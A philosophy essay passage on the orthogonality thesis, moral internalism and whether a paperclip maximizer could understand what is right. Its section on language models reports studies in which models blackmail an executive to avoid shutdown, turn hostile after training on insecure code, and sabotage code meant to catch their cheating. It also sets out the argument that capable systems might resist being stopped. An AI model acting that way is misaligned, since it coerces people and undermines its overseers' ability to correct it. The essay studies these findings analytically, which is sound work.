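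Part of Roskies's evidence is physiological. Most people sweat slightly more when they see emotionally charged pictures, but the patients do not, and she takes this as a sign that their moral beliefs no longer motivate them. Her argument needs patients who have moral knowledge but lack motivation, because it concerns the link between the two.

Michael Cholbi answered that the patients do not have moral beliefs. Roskies (2006) replies in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that, given Cholbi's own commitments, he can't explain the patients' behaviour without attributing moral beliefs to them. Their judgements are not entirely normal, however. Studies summarized by Cima and colleagues found that these patients are more willing than other people to approve of personal harms that would save more lives, such as pushing the man off the footbridge.

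In a different reply from 2008, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine argue that internalists are talking about the judgement someone makes in a real situation about what she herself ought to do. Roskies's evidence comes largely from laboratory questions about imaginary situations. A patient might know that people should keep their promises and still not think, when a friend is waiting for him, "I ought to go now". He would then lack the judgement as well as the motive, so he would not be a counterexample to judgement internalism.

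Kennett and Fine's reply is a good defence of internalism about human judgement, because it shows that these patients may not be counterexamples. But the universalist needs moral understanding to move a paperclip maximizer too, and the reply doesn't show that it would. The patients' poor decisions also don't show that amorality makes an agent less capable. The patients neglect their own interests as well as other people's, which suggests a general problem in turning judgements into action, whereas the maximizer has no trouble acting on its judgements about paperclips.

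### Machines that learn arbitrary goals

Dung finds more direct evidence in reinforcement learning against the claim that failing to see moral truth would make an agent less capable. Engineers can train real systems to pursue almost any reward they choose, with some exceptions, such as rewards that come too rarely to learn from. Systems that play video games have even become extremely good at pursuing rewards that make no sense. Some have learned to collect points by going in circles forever instead of playing the game as its makers intended.

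This favours orthogonality, but a racing game contains nobody to understand or cooperate with, so success at it doesn't test Railton's argument or the argument from prediction. Dung says it is an open question whether engineers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever reward they chose. If only some rewards would work, that would indirectly limit the goals of very capable machines, although the limit might have nothing to do with morality. He also notes that the argument may not extend to systems trained in other ways.

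Language models are a better test because they know a great deal about human morality. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before doing it. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

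In these results, models seem to judge an act wrong and do it anyway, which bears on the link between judgement and motivation. Internalists have at least two replies. The first is that a model that writes "this is unethical" may only be continuing a familiar kind of story, and its written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour. The second is that the model may have a real moral motive that the threat of shutdown outweighed, and most internalists would allow that this can happen. The second reply keeps the claim that moral knowledge motivates but gives up the claim that the motive always prevails, and the argument against the maximizer needs both claims.

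Other experiments test whether training in one kind of bad conduct affects the rest of a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for, while the original model gave none. The same kind of training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

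Anthropic researchers found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025). In 12% of trials, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks sabotaged code for detecting such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its bad behaviour did not spread in the same way.

Someone sympathetic to Railton could find support here. What a model learns from an act seems to depend on what the act would say about a person who did it, much as his students' trust in their roommate depends on whether the roommate beckoned or waved. This suggests that a model's dispositions are connected, and that engineers may find it hard to change one without changing others. But the connection is between different kinds of bad conduct. To show that the model also became less capable, one would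 need evidence of damage to skills such as chemistry or planning, and even then the cause might be crude training rather than a lack of moral understanding. These models also learned from human writing, in which insecure code, cheating and malice may go together for reasons that would not apply to a mind trained differently.

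## Is there a good case for counting good ends as part of intelligence?

A paperclip maximizer might predict people perfectly, plan without error and lose nothing by being indifferent to morality. A universalist internalist can still refuse to call it intelligent, on the grounds that an intelligent being would have better ends. She would be using a thick notion of intelligence, which requires good or reasonable goals as well as the ability to achieve them. A thin notion requires only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

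### The man who counts blades of grass

Danaher explains in Philosophical Disquisitions that philosophers sometimes consider people's motives when judging how rational or intelligent they are. Such philosophers would call a man whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world irrational or mentally deficient. Economists generally ignore motives. They would call the grass-counter as rational as anyone else, as long as he ranks his desires consistently and acts on the ranking. Danaher places Bostrom nearer to the economists, except that Bostrom also requires great skill at getting what one wants.

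Everyday speech gives the philosophers some support. If a gifted chemist abandoned her laboratory and her children to count blades of grass, her family would worry that something was wrong with her mind. But they would probably be assuming that she still loved her children underneath and would be horrified by what she had done if she recovered. That assumption doesn't fit the grass-counter in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), whose only pleasure is counting grass and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls describes him as otherwise intelligent, and most people would probably think him strange but not stupid.

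Heylighen reports a similar complaint about machines. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines to maximize human happiness, and Yudkowsky imagined one that measured happiness by counting smiles and so filled the universe with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard and others objected that reducing happiness to smiley faces, or maximizing paperclips, is hardly a sign of intelligence. They are right about a machine that wants people to be happy and mistakes smiley faces for happiness, because it fails at its own goal. King Midas was foolish in the same way, since he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold when he also wanted to eat and to embrace his family. The paperclip maximizer does not fail like this, because it wants only paperclips and gets them.

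### Bostrom's choice of word

Bostrom foresaw a dispute about words and chose "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers use "rationality" for something "normatively thicker" than he had in mind. Parfit, for example, calls a man irrational for not caring what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Bostrom accepts that it can matter whether a system's behaviour is prudent or morally justifiable, but he worries that such questions could make us overlook systems that fail those standards and are still very powerful.

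A defender of thick intelligence can answer that Bostrom himself did not keep to the thin notion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Ethics is presumably a domain of interest, so a machine that met this definition would be much better than humans at thinking about what is worth doing.

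### Two meanings of "intelligence" in one argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this into an objection to the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They distinguish general intelligence, which is the human kind and includes thinking about one's goals, from instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find means to a given goal. They think the argument slides from one to the other:

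1. Superintelligent AI, in the general sense of "intelligent", is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence, in the instrumental sense, can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises when they are read this way, but object that the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "feathers are light" and "nothing light is dark" don't show that there are no dark feathers. Adding that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because orthogonality would then hold for one part of the machine's intelligence, and the rest might still restrict its goals.

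Repairing the argument would require using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that every goal is compatible with it. People can think about their goals, sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, and act on the revised goals. Even someone brought up to maximize paperclips could do this. Anyone who expects a general superintelligence to keep such a goal must say that it could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act accordingly. Müller and Cannon say that all four options conflict with what we observe in humans.

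Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be so dangerous if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs that play chess or Go far better than any person threaten nobody, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realizes it could play better if it secured more computing power, a supply of electricity and its own survival. Müller and Cannon argue that this computer would have to step outside the "frame" of chess, the range of things it treats as relevant. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a machine that could change frames like the general could also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

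Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, much improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On the standard picture, the machine can reach the thought "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not the thought "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find that line arbitrary.

They agree that instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they say they may have overlooked a sound argument for existential risk. They also accept orthogonality for instrumental intelligence, so they do not deny that a paperclip maximizer with thin intelligence is possible. But they give the internalist a reason to use "intelligent" in a sense that the maximizer might not satisfy.

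### More options or different values

The line seems less arbitrary when stated using the expected-utility rule. A chess program considers only policies made of chess moves. With a wider frame, it could also consider buying processors or bribing its opponent. It would have more policies to compare and more outcomes to forecast, but its scoring function, U, could still count only wins. The thought about being turned off is a forecast about wins, whereas the thought that some things matter more than winning would affect the program's choices only if U changed.

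The general's decision fits the same pattern, since she gives up the battle to win the war and her larger goal stays the same. Müller and Cannon give a better example, an adult who lets a young child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game. He does set aside the goal of winning, but he presumably cared about the child before the game.

In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a discussion of the paper that Cannon opened on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that another parent might play to win to teach the child that the world is a hard place. Both parents can consider more than the game, but they care about different things. Cannon writes in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that people usually understand the danger from AI as machines not taking the same things to be relevant as humans do. A maximizer could be superb at finding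 whatever is relevant to paperclips and treat suffering as relevant only when it affected production.

Müller and Cannon could reply that a mind need not keep its utility function fixed. They cite the philosopher Olav Vassend, who observes that nothing in formal decision theory prevents an agent from updating its utility function while leaving its probabilities unchanged. But formal decision theory provides no standard for judging whether the new function is better than the old one, so the agent would have to get that standard from somewhere else.

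### Being able to change a goal and wanting to

Häggström answers that the maximizer would use the standard it already has. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since otherwise it would not fit the definition, but he leaves open how often it would. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because he defines an AI's goals as what it acts to achieve. But he thinks reflection would rarely change those goals. A maximizer wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would usually decide against it, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Dung relies on the same point in replying that the maximizer could reconsider its goal but would normally have no motive to change it.

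There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds, unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the stronger machine will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer would accept, because giving up its original goal would lead to more paperclips than keeping it.

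The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems were more important than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is too convenient, because if we say that any agent that reconsiders and abandons its final goal never really had that goal, no example could count against the claim that final goals are stable. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

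He has a better answer to the complaint about AlphaGo's thoughts. He distinguishes being able to consider whether a statement is true from being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will prevent it from concluding that the moon is. Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, the machine will reject this thought because it is false. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the machine can accept the thought and still care only about Go.

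One of the paper's authors says in the LessWrong discussion that they did mean "utility" in Jeremy Bentham's sense of pleasure and pain. He adds that, as they interpret orthogonality, a machine could not even consider whether more utility is better than less. Another commenter answers that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. This reply seems right, since Bostrom's thesis is about goals, not beliefs.

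Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. Häggström suggests that we do so because we don't know clearly what we want, so our flexibility may come from confusion rather than intelligence. That may be true of a student who keeps changing careers, but it is less convincing for someone who gives up a prejudice after thinking hard. A LessWrong commenter gives a more useful example. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both become far more intelligent without changing sides, because their loyalties come from history rather than logic. Anyone who claims that intelligence would make them both give up nationalism has to show why.

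In the same discussion, one of the authors concedes that they have no theory of goals, and that there may have to be a fixed goal for judging the others. Another answer, apparently also from the authors, says they assume the results of reflecting on goals are "not random". A commenter points out that this isn't enough to make us safe, because reflection might predictably lead machines to values that are terrible for us. The universalist internalist needs reflection to lead to morality from every starting point, including the goal of maximizing paperclips.

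More recently, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) challenged the assumption that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. According to the paper, an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has, apparently because it no longer has the goal it would be failing to serve. If this is correct, a maximizer that gave up its goal of making paperclips would not be making a mistake about means.

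The paper's argument would refute the claim that instrumental rationality requires the maximizer to keep its goal. It is less effective against Häggström, who can rely on a description of how the maximizer chooses while it still wants paperclips. The argument also gives the maximizer no reason to drop the goal. To show that it has such a reason, a critic would have to appeal to ends-rationality, the paper's term for choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons, and explain why a capable machine must have it.

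### When is a new definition legitimate?

Instead of showing that intelligent agents abandon bad goals, someone might define intelligence so that agents who keep bad goals don't count as intelligent. Yudkowsky compares this to the No True Scotsman fallacy. Finding one Scotsman who takes sugar in his porridge would refute the claim that no Scotsman does. But if the speaker replies that no "true" Scotsman does, he has made his statement true by definition, and it is no longer a claim about what Scots eat. Similarly, "no intelligent machine would turn us into paperclips" is not a prediction about how machines will behave if the speaker would refuse to call any machine that did so intelligent.

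But people sometimes have good reasons to exclude things from a category. Zoologists were right to stop counting whales as fish. They had reasons other than winning an argument about whales, such as how mammals breathe and feed their young. People could also learn something useful from the new classification, such as that a whale has to come up for air. By the same standard, a new definition of intelligence is legitimate if it has grounds independent of the dispute about the maximizer, and if we learn something new about the agent by applying it.

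| Proposed requirement for intelligence | Independent grounds? | Anything new about the maximizer? |
|---|---|---|
| Having goals worth pursuing | Yes, some philosophers already judged people this way | No, we already knew its goal |
| Being able to reflect on its goals (Müller and Cannon) | Yes, human beings can do it | Yes, but the maximizer may well be able to |
| Giving up bad goals after reflection | Some, since people occasionally do | Only if evidence shows that capable agents generally do this |
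| Having many values that direct its attention (Heylighen) | Yes, the difficulty of deciding what is relevant | Yes, it would plan badly, if Heylighen is right |
| Being moved by whatever is right | None apart from universalist internalism | No, we already knew that it was unmoved |
| Being skilled at reaching its goals (Bostrom) | Yes, the need to predict what a system will do | Yes, how much it could achieve |

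Yudkowsky speaks of a definition "contrived to exclude paperclip maximization", which is unfair to the philosophers who would call the grass-counter irrational. He himself says that some philosophers adopted thick definitions in response to Hume. These philosophers have independent grounds for their usage, but it fails the other half of the test. We have to decide that paperclips are not worth pursuing before we can call the maximizer unintelligent, so we learn nothing more about it by calling it that.

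A defender of the thick notion may object that the test favours words that help us make predictions. "Murder" doesn't help a detective work out how the victim died, yet we need a word that condemns some killings. "Unintelligent" could likewise condemn the maximizer's goal. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but we would still need an argument that the goal is bad, and calling it unintelligent doesn't provide one.

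If we distinguish wisdom from intelligence, we can also call the maximizer intelligent but unwise, which criticizes its goal without casting doubt on its abilities. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws this distinction, concluding that "wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it", though it concedes that the boundary is not sharp. The paper rejects the suggestion that wisdom is just what a sufficiently intelligent system would show by looking further ahead, considering everyone affected and avoiding irreversible losses. Its reason is that a perfectly intelligent optimizer with the goal of maximizing paperclips would cover the universe with them.

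Müller and Cannon's requirement is the most defensible of the thick ones, because reflecting on goals is a real ability that an agent might lack. But a maximizer that can write excellent ethics papers and compare its goal with others seems to have this ability, even if it always decides in favour of paperclips. And even if it lacked the ability, it might still be generally intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI system's errors on some tasks do not by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. A machine that surpassed us in physics, engineering and persuasion could still be unable to reflect on its own goals.

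Requiring an intelligent agent to give up bad goals would tell us something new only if the requirement were based on a discovery about how capable agents behave. If researchers found that capable agents always abandon bad goals, orthogonality would be false even for thin intelligence, and the internalist would not need a new definition. Heylighen's proposal is also a claim about capability, and the values he thinks a capable mind needs do not have to be good.

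Counting good ends as part of intelligence also doesn't remove the conflict with universalist internalism, which is about beings that understand what is right. Even if we stop calling the maximizer intelligent, we still have to say whether it understands what is right.

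## What is lost when intelligence is defined to include good ends?

A thick definition has drawbacks for anyone who uses the word "intelligence" to compare minds. They are easiest to see by comparison with a thin definition precise enough to calculate with.

### A measure that ignores the agent's own goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common. Robert Sternberg, for instance, defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, which for one person may be good grades and for another a career in basketball. Legg and Hutter concluded that an agent is more intelligent the better it does at reaching goals across many different environments, and they turned this idea into a formula:

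Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
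- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for more.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests reward it too. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Different weights would change the agents' scores, but the scores would still measure performance.

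Because the sum covers so many environments, a high score requires breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter say that a crude program that remembers which actions have paid off would score higher. So thin intelligence need not be narrow, even though Müller and Cannon illustrate it with programs that take into account only what is on the board.

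The environment supplies the reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and it earns a dollar whenever it is right. The formula measures how much the agent wins, without including what it would do with the money or what it wants when nobody is testing it.

A paperclip maximizer might score badly because it had no interest in the dollars. To measure its ability, the tester would have to reward it with something it wanted, such as steel. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a related simplification. They say a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but for convenience they treat this system as part of the environment.

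The measure has other faults, but they have nothing to do with whether an agent's ends are good. Nobody can compute it exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test. The scores also depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure complexity, so a different language could change which of two agents scores higher.

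### Multiplying by goodness

Suppose, to keep the sum short, that there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Two systems can each expect rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in them. Each system's score is then

0.9 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.725

One system's goal is to cure malaria and the other's is to make paperclips. The simplest way to make the score thick is to multiply it by 1 if a system's ends are acceptable and by 0 if they are not. The table adds a much weaker system that also has the goal of curing malaria, but whose expected rewards are only 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.

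| System | Thin score | Multiplier for ends | Thick score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable malaria-curer | 0.725 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Paperclip maximizer | 0.725 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak malaria-curer | 0.225 | 1 | 0.225 |

The thick score separates the two capable systems, as its defender wants. But suppose the maximizer competes with each of the others for a shipment of steel, which they need for their laboratories. From the thick scores, we might expect it to lose both times. From the thin scores, we might expect an even contest with the capable malaria-curer and an easy win over the weak one. The thin score is an average over many environments, so it can't tell us for certain who would win a particular contest, but it is a much better guide than a score that depends on what the winner would do with the steel. We also can't recover the thin scores from the thick ones, because every system with unacceptable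 ends scores 0, however capable it is.

A graded multiplier has a similar problem. If mediocre ends earn a multiplier of 0.5, a thick score of 0.3 could belong to a capable system with mediocre ends (0.6 × 0.5) or to a weak system with excellent ones (0.3 × 1). The defender could preserve this information by publishing both factors. But one factor would be thin intelligence and the other a moral judgement, so she would be separating ability from ends, as Bostrom does.

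Legg and Hutter have a reply to people who want to add consciousness, emotion or free will to the definition. If the addition improves an agent's performance in some environment, it already raises the agent's score under their formula. If it doesn't, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful machines. The same reply applies to good ends. If kindness made agents better at achieving goals in general, kind agents would have higher thin scores, and researchers could discover this by testing them.

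### Judging people and machines

If good ends are part of intelligence, we can't know that anyone is intelligent until we know which ends are good. Before calling a chess champion intelligent, we would have to decide whether a life devoted to chess is worthwhile. A defender of this definition could exclude only agents with plainly terrible ends, such as torture, which nearly everyone agrees is bad. But the maximizer's goal is pointless rather than cruel, so the definition would have to exclude pointless ends too, and people disagree much more about those. A nihilist, who thinks that no end is better than any other, would have to conclude that nobody is intelligent.

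If intelligence included having good ends, people who disagree about ethics would also have to disagree about how intelligent a machine is. Two examiners could agree about every problem a machine solved and every mistake it made, yet score it differently because of its goal. If the goal were to abolish livestock farming, an examiner who admired it might give the machine 0.725, while one who found it absurd would give it 0. No further test of the machine's abilities could resolve their disagreement.

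Thin definitions don't guarantee agreement either. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that rival ways of measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human abilities, can produce different results for the same system. Values also affect thin tests, since someone has to decide which skills to test and how much each should count. But once examiners have chosen a test, they can agree on the result without agreeing about how anyone should live.

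A thick definition also changes what we can say about brilliant people who do terrible things. Armstrong begins his defence of orthogonality with scientists and mathematicians whose morals varied widely. He counts Darwin as very humanitarian, Newton as vindictive and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral. His examples of genuinely evil behaviour include these four:

- Philipp Lenard, a Nobel-winning physicist who supported the Nazis
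- Oswald Teichmüller, a mathematician who was also a committed Nazi
- Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs
- Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist whose unit in the Japanese army experimented on prisoners

On a thick definition, none of these men was intelligent once he had adopted his worst aims. Kaczynski would have stopped being intelligent between proving his theorems and building his first bomb, even if he could still have proved them.

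Armstrong says only that such cases hint that intelligence has little effect on ethics, and a short list of chosen examples can't show more than that. These men also had ordinary human concerns, so they are poor models of the maximizer. They are better evidence about how we use the word "intelligence", since most people would find it natural to say that a brilliant man did terrible things. A defender of the broader definition might answer that each of them had a blind spot. Lenard had one even if intelligence is defined without good ends, because he dismissed Einstein's theory of relativity as "Jewish physics" and so got the physics wrong. But Kaczynski's bombings had no bearing on whether his theorems were true.

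We would also need a new word for what "intelligence" used to mean. Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better term because "intelligence" has too many connotations, though he keeps "intelligence" and treats the two as synonyms. Bostrom offers "optimization process" as a more neutral name for a cognitive system. The change would be a small nuisance if everyone made it at once, but until everyone had, readers would have to work out which sense of "intelligence" each paper and test result used.

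### The danger without the word

Yudkowsky objects that defining intelligence to include good ends doesn't change what an agent can do. If an agent can build Dyson spheres, he says, it doesn't matter for practical purposes whether we define it as intelligent or its ends as reasonable. Such an agent would have solved problems in mining, transport and engineering that are well beyond us. The sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so capturing even a tiny fraction of it would give the agent far more energy than all of us use together. If its sphere blocked the Earth's sunlight, we would freeze regardless of how we had defined intelligence.

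The argument that such a machine could be dangerous doesn't need the disputed word either:

1. People may one day build a system that is far better than we are at predicting events and finding plans that achieve its goals.
2. A system with these skills could have more or less any final goal.
3. For a wide range of final goals, it helps to stay in operation, keep the goal unchanged and acquire resources.
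4. So such a system might take resources that people need and resist their attempts to stop it.

Bostrom calls the third claim, in a more general form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Because the argument refers to the same skills throughout, it doesn't switch between two meanings of "intelligence", which is what Müller and Cannon object to. They could still reject it, but only by making a claim about the world, such as that any system this good at planning would give up a pointless goal. The conclusion is also only about what might happen, because orthogonality doesn't establish how likely a dangerous combination of ability and goal is.

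### How researchers now define general AI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. None of the ten abilities requires an AI to have particular ends, so a paperclip maximizer could score 100%. Planning, for example, means working out steps towards a specific goal, whatever that goal is.

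In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, including Legg, propose a different set of ten faculties and would compare each system with a broad sample of adults. They class alignment with human values as a "propensity", which concerns what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. They think propensities matter a great deal for safety but leave them outside the ten faculties. They even list deception and persuasion among the social skills, with a warning that these could be harmful. The closest they come to requiring good conduct is including the ability to act according to social norms. The maximizer could have that ability and use it only when following the norms led to more paperclips.

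*Position Paper* (2025) is even further from the thick view. It defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf" in almost any situation. It adds that we should not expect such agents to be perfectly aligned, just as we don't expect people or pets to behave perfectly even after long training.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) lists three established definitions of general intelligence: the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests, the capacity to achieve goals in diverse environments, and efficiency at acquiring new skills. None of them mentions good ends. The paper then questions whether general intelligence is valuable at all over evolutionary time, so it evidently does not treat value as part of the meaning of "intelligence".

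Researchers who report progress towards general intelligence under these definitions are not reporting progress towards good ends, and a reader who had the thick sense of the word in mind would misunderstand them. This doesn't prove that a philosopher who uses the thick sense is mistaken, because these are only a few definitions, and people who set out to measure ability could be expected to leave ends aside.

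### What a defender of the thick sense can say

A defender can object that the thin definition assumes ability and ends are separate. Heylighen makes this complaint about classical decision theory, which treats an agent's knowledge and values as independent. In living things, he argues, the two evolved together because both served survival and growth, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That would explain why a bat knows a lot about catching moths and nothing about tides.

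Using Legg and Hutter's measure does not require assuming that every goal is compatible with every level of ability. The measure only records how well an agent performs. If no mind with a single arbitrary goal could plan well, the paperclip maximizer would score low on it even if the tester rewarded it with steel. Testing Heylighen's view therefore requires a thin measure, one that does not count good ends as part of intelligence.

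The defender's better answer is to use a different word for the thick sense. Bostrom leaves "rationality" free for it, but economists use that word in a thin sense. "Wisdom" is less likely to mislead, since few people would think a high score on a reasoning test proves someone is wise.

With either word, a universalist internalist can still condemn the maximizer without changing her view of what is right. She can say that only a fool would turn a galaxy into paperclips, and her opponents would then have to argue with her about value. But she could no longer infer from a machine's great abilities that its ends must be good, because she would first have to show that such an able machine must also be wise.

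## Can the paperclip maximizer be said not to understand what is right?

A universalist internalist can grant that the maximizer is intelligent but deny that it has ever truly understood what is right, however well it talks about the subject. The maximizer is then no exception to her claim that such understanding motivates everyone who has it. Long before anyone wrote about paperclip maximizers, philosophers gave much the same reply in debates about people who seem to know right from wrong but not to care.

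### Brink's amoralist

In the 1980s, the American philosopher David Brink used the amoralist to attack internalism. An amoralist might say that it is wrong to leave a debt unpaid, and explain why, yet have no inclination to pay his own. Internalism implies that nobody could be like this. Brink replied that we can easily conceive of such a person, and that philosophers who try to give him a reason to be moral assume that he might exist.

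The blog post *amoralist challenge to internalism* (2005) quotes Brink's description of someone who regards certain demands as moral, "and not simply as conventional moral demands", and is still unmoved. The post concludes that this is coherent and that we should therefore reject internalism. That conclusion is premature, because people can also seem to imagine an impossible case, such as a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves, and notice the contradiction only when they ask who shaves the barber.

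*The Externalist and the Amoralist* contains the opposing complaint that if someone can believe that a thing is good and not care about it at all, it is "wholly mysterious" how she differs from someone without the belief. But she can differ in what she says and infers. A man who believes that he ought to pay his debts will say so when asked, and will infer that his neighbour ought to pay too. Similarly, a maximizer with true beliefs about ethics could correctly answer ethical questions that it would otherwise get wrong.

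### Moral words in inverted commas

The British philosopher R. M. Hare offered internalists an answer in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A man who says "I ought to pay" but feels no motivation to do so may mean only that most people would say he ought to. He would then be using "ought" in inverted commas, as an atheist might call a shrine "holy" because believers do. His statement would be about society, so it wouldn't show that anyone can make a moral judgement and be unmoved by it.

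Brink's description is meant to block this answer. Suppose the amoralist thinks, unlike everyone he knows, that eating meat is wrong. He argues skilfully for this view but eats meat anyway. He can't be reporting his neighbours' opinion, though a defender of Hare might say that he is reporting what they would think if they reflected for longer. This extended answer fits the maximizer fairly well. If it can predict what humans would conclude after further moral argument, it can state a verdict that nobody has yet reached and still be reporting only what humans would think.

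Michael Smith defends the internalist answer differently in *The Moral Problem*. He thinks the amoralist is trying to make moral judgements and failing, and need not be talking about other people's opinions. Smith compares him to a woman blind from birth who wears a machine that lets her feel the colours of surfaces through her skin. She applies the word "red" as reliably as anyone. Yet some philosophers would deny that she has the concept of red, because they think having it requires being able to see red things as red in suitable conditions. Her reliability doesn't settle whether she has the concept, and the same is true of the amoralist's reliable use of "right".

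The comparison weakens Brink's argument without proving internalism. In both disputes, the two sides agree that something is missing: the blind woman lacks an experience and the amoralist lacks a motive. They disagree about whether the missing experience or motive is part of the concept, and the comparison can't settle that.

Smith therefore gives a separate argument, about a decent woman whose motivation changes when she changes her mind about how she ought to vote. An externalist has to explain this by a general desire to do whatever is right, and Smith thinks that such a desire would make her care about morality in the abstract and not about the people affected. Externalists can reply that a good person may care about both. In any case, the argument concerns people who are already good, which the maximizer is not.

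### What internalism rules out

Dung grants the internalists' answer and asks what it implies about a superintelligence. He assumes a strong version of judgement internalism, with no exceptions for irrational or abnormal minds. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns all humans into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the machine did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, but it does not rule out the killing, which Dung says is "not comforting."

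He reads internalism as a conceptual claim about when we can say that someone has made a moral judgement, so it does not predict what a machine will do. Similarly, bachelors are unmarried by definition, but a bachelor can still marry, and we then stop calling him a bachelor.

Dung says internalists usually accept that a professor of moral philosophy could have an excellent theoretical grasp of the subject but no motivation to behave morally. They deny only that she makes genuine moral judgements. Perhaps she uses moral words in Hare's sense, or isn't fully competent with them. On all these accounts, her judgements don't count as genuine moral judgements because they don't motivate her, not because she lacks intelligence.

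Not every internalist thinks that the connection between moral judgement and motivation is conceptual. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) mention the possibility that it is an empirical fact about what moral judgements essentially do, which we would have to discover as chemists discovered the composition of water. Dung's conclusion still holds on this view. Just as a clear liquid that turns out to contain no hydrogen is a real liquid other than water, a state that turns out to lack the connection to motivation is a real state other than a moral judgement, and the paperclip maximizer could still be in it.

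A universalist could make the bolder claim that grasping a moral truth *causes* a motive in every possible mind. That would be a prediction about machines, and Dung's point about concepts would not address it. But she would need evidence for it and could no longer say that it was true by definition.

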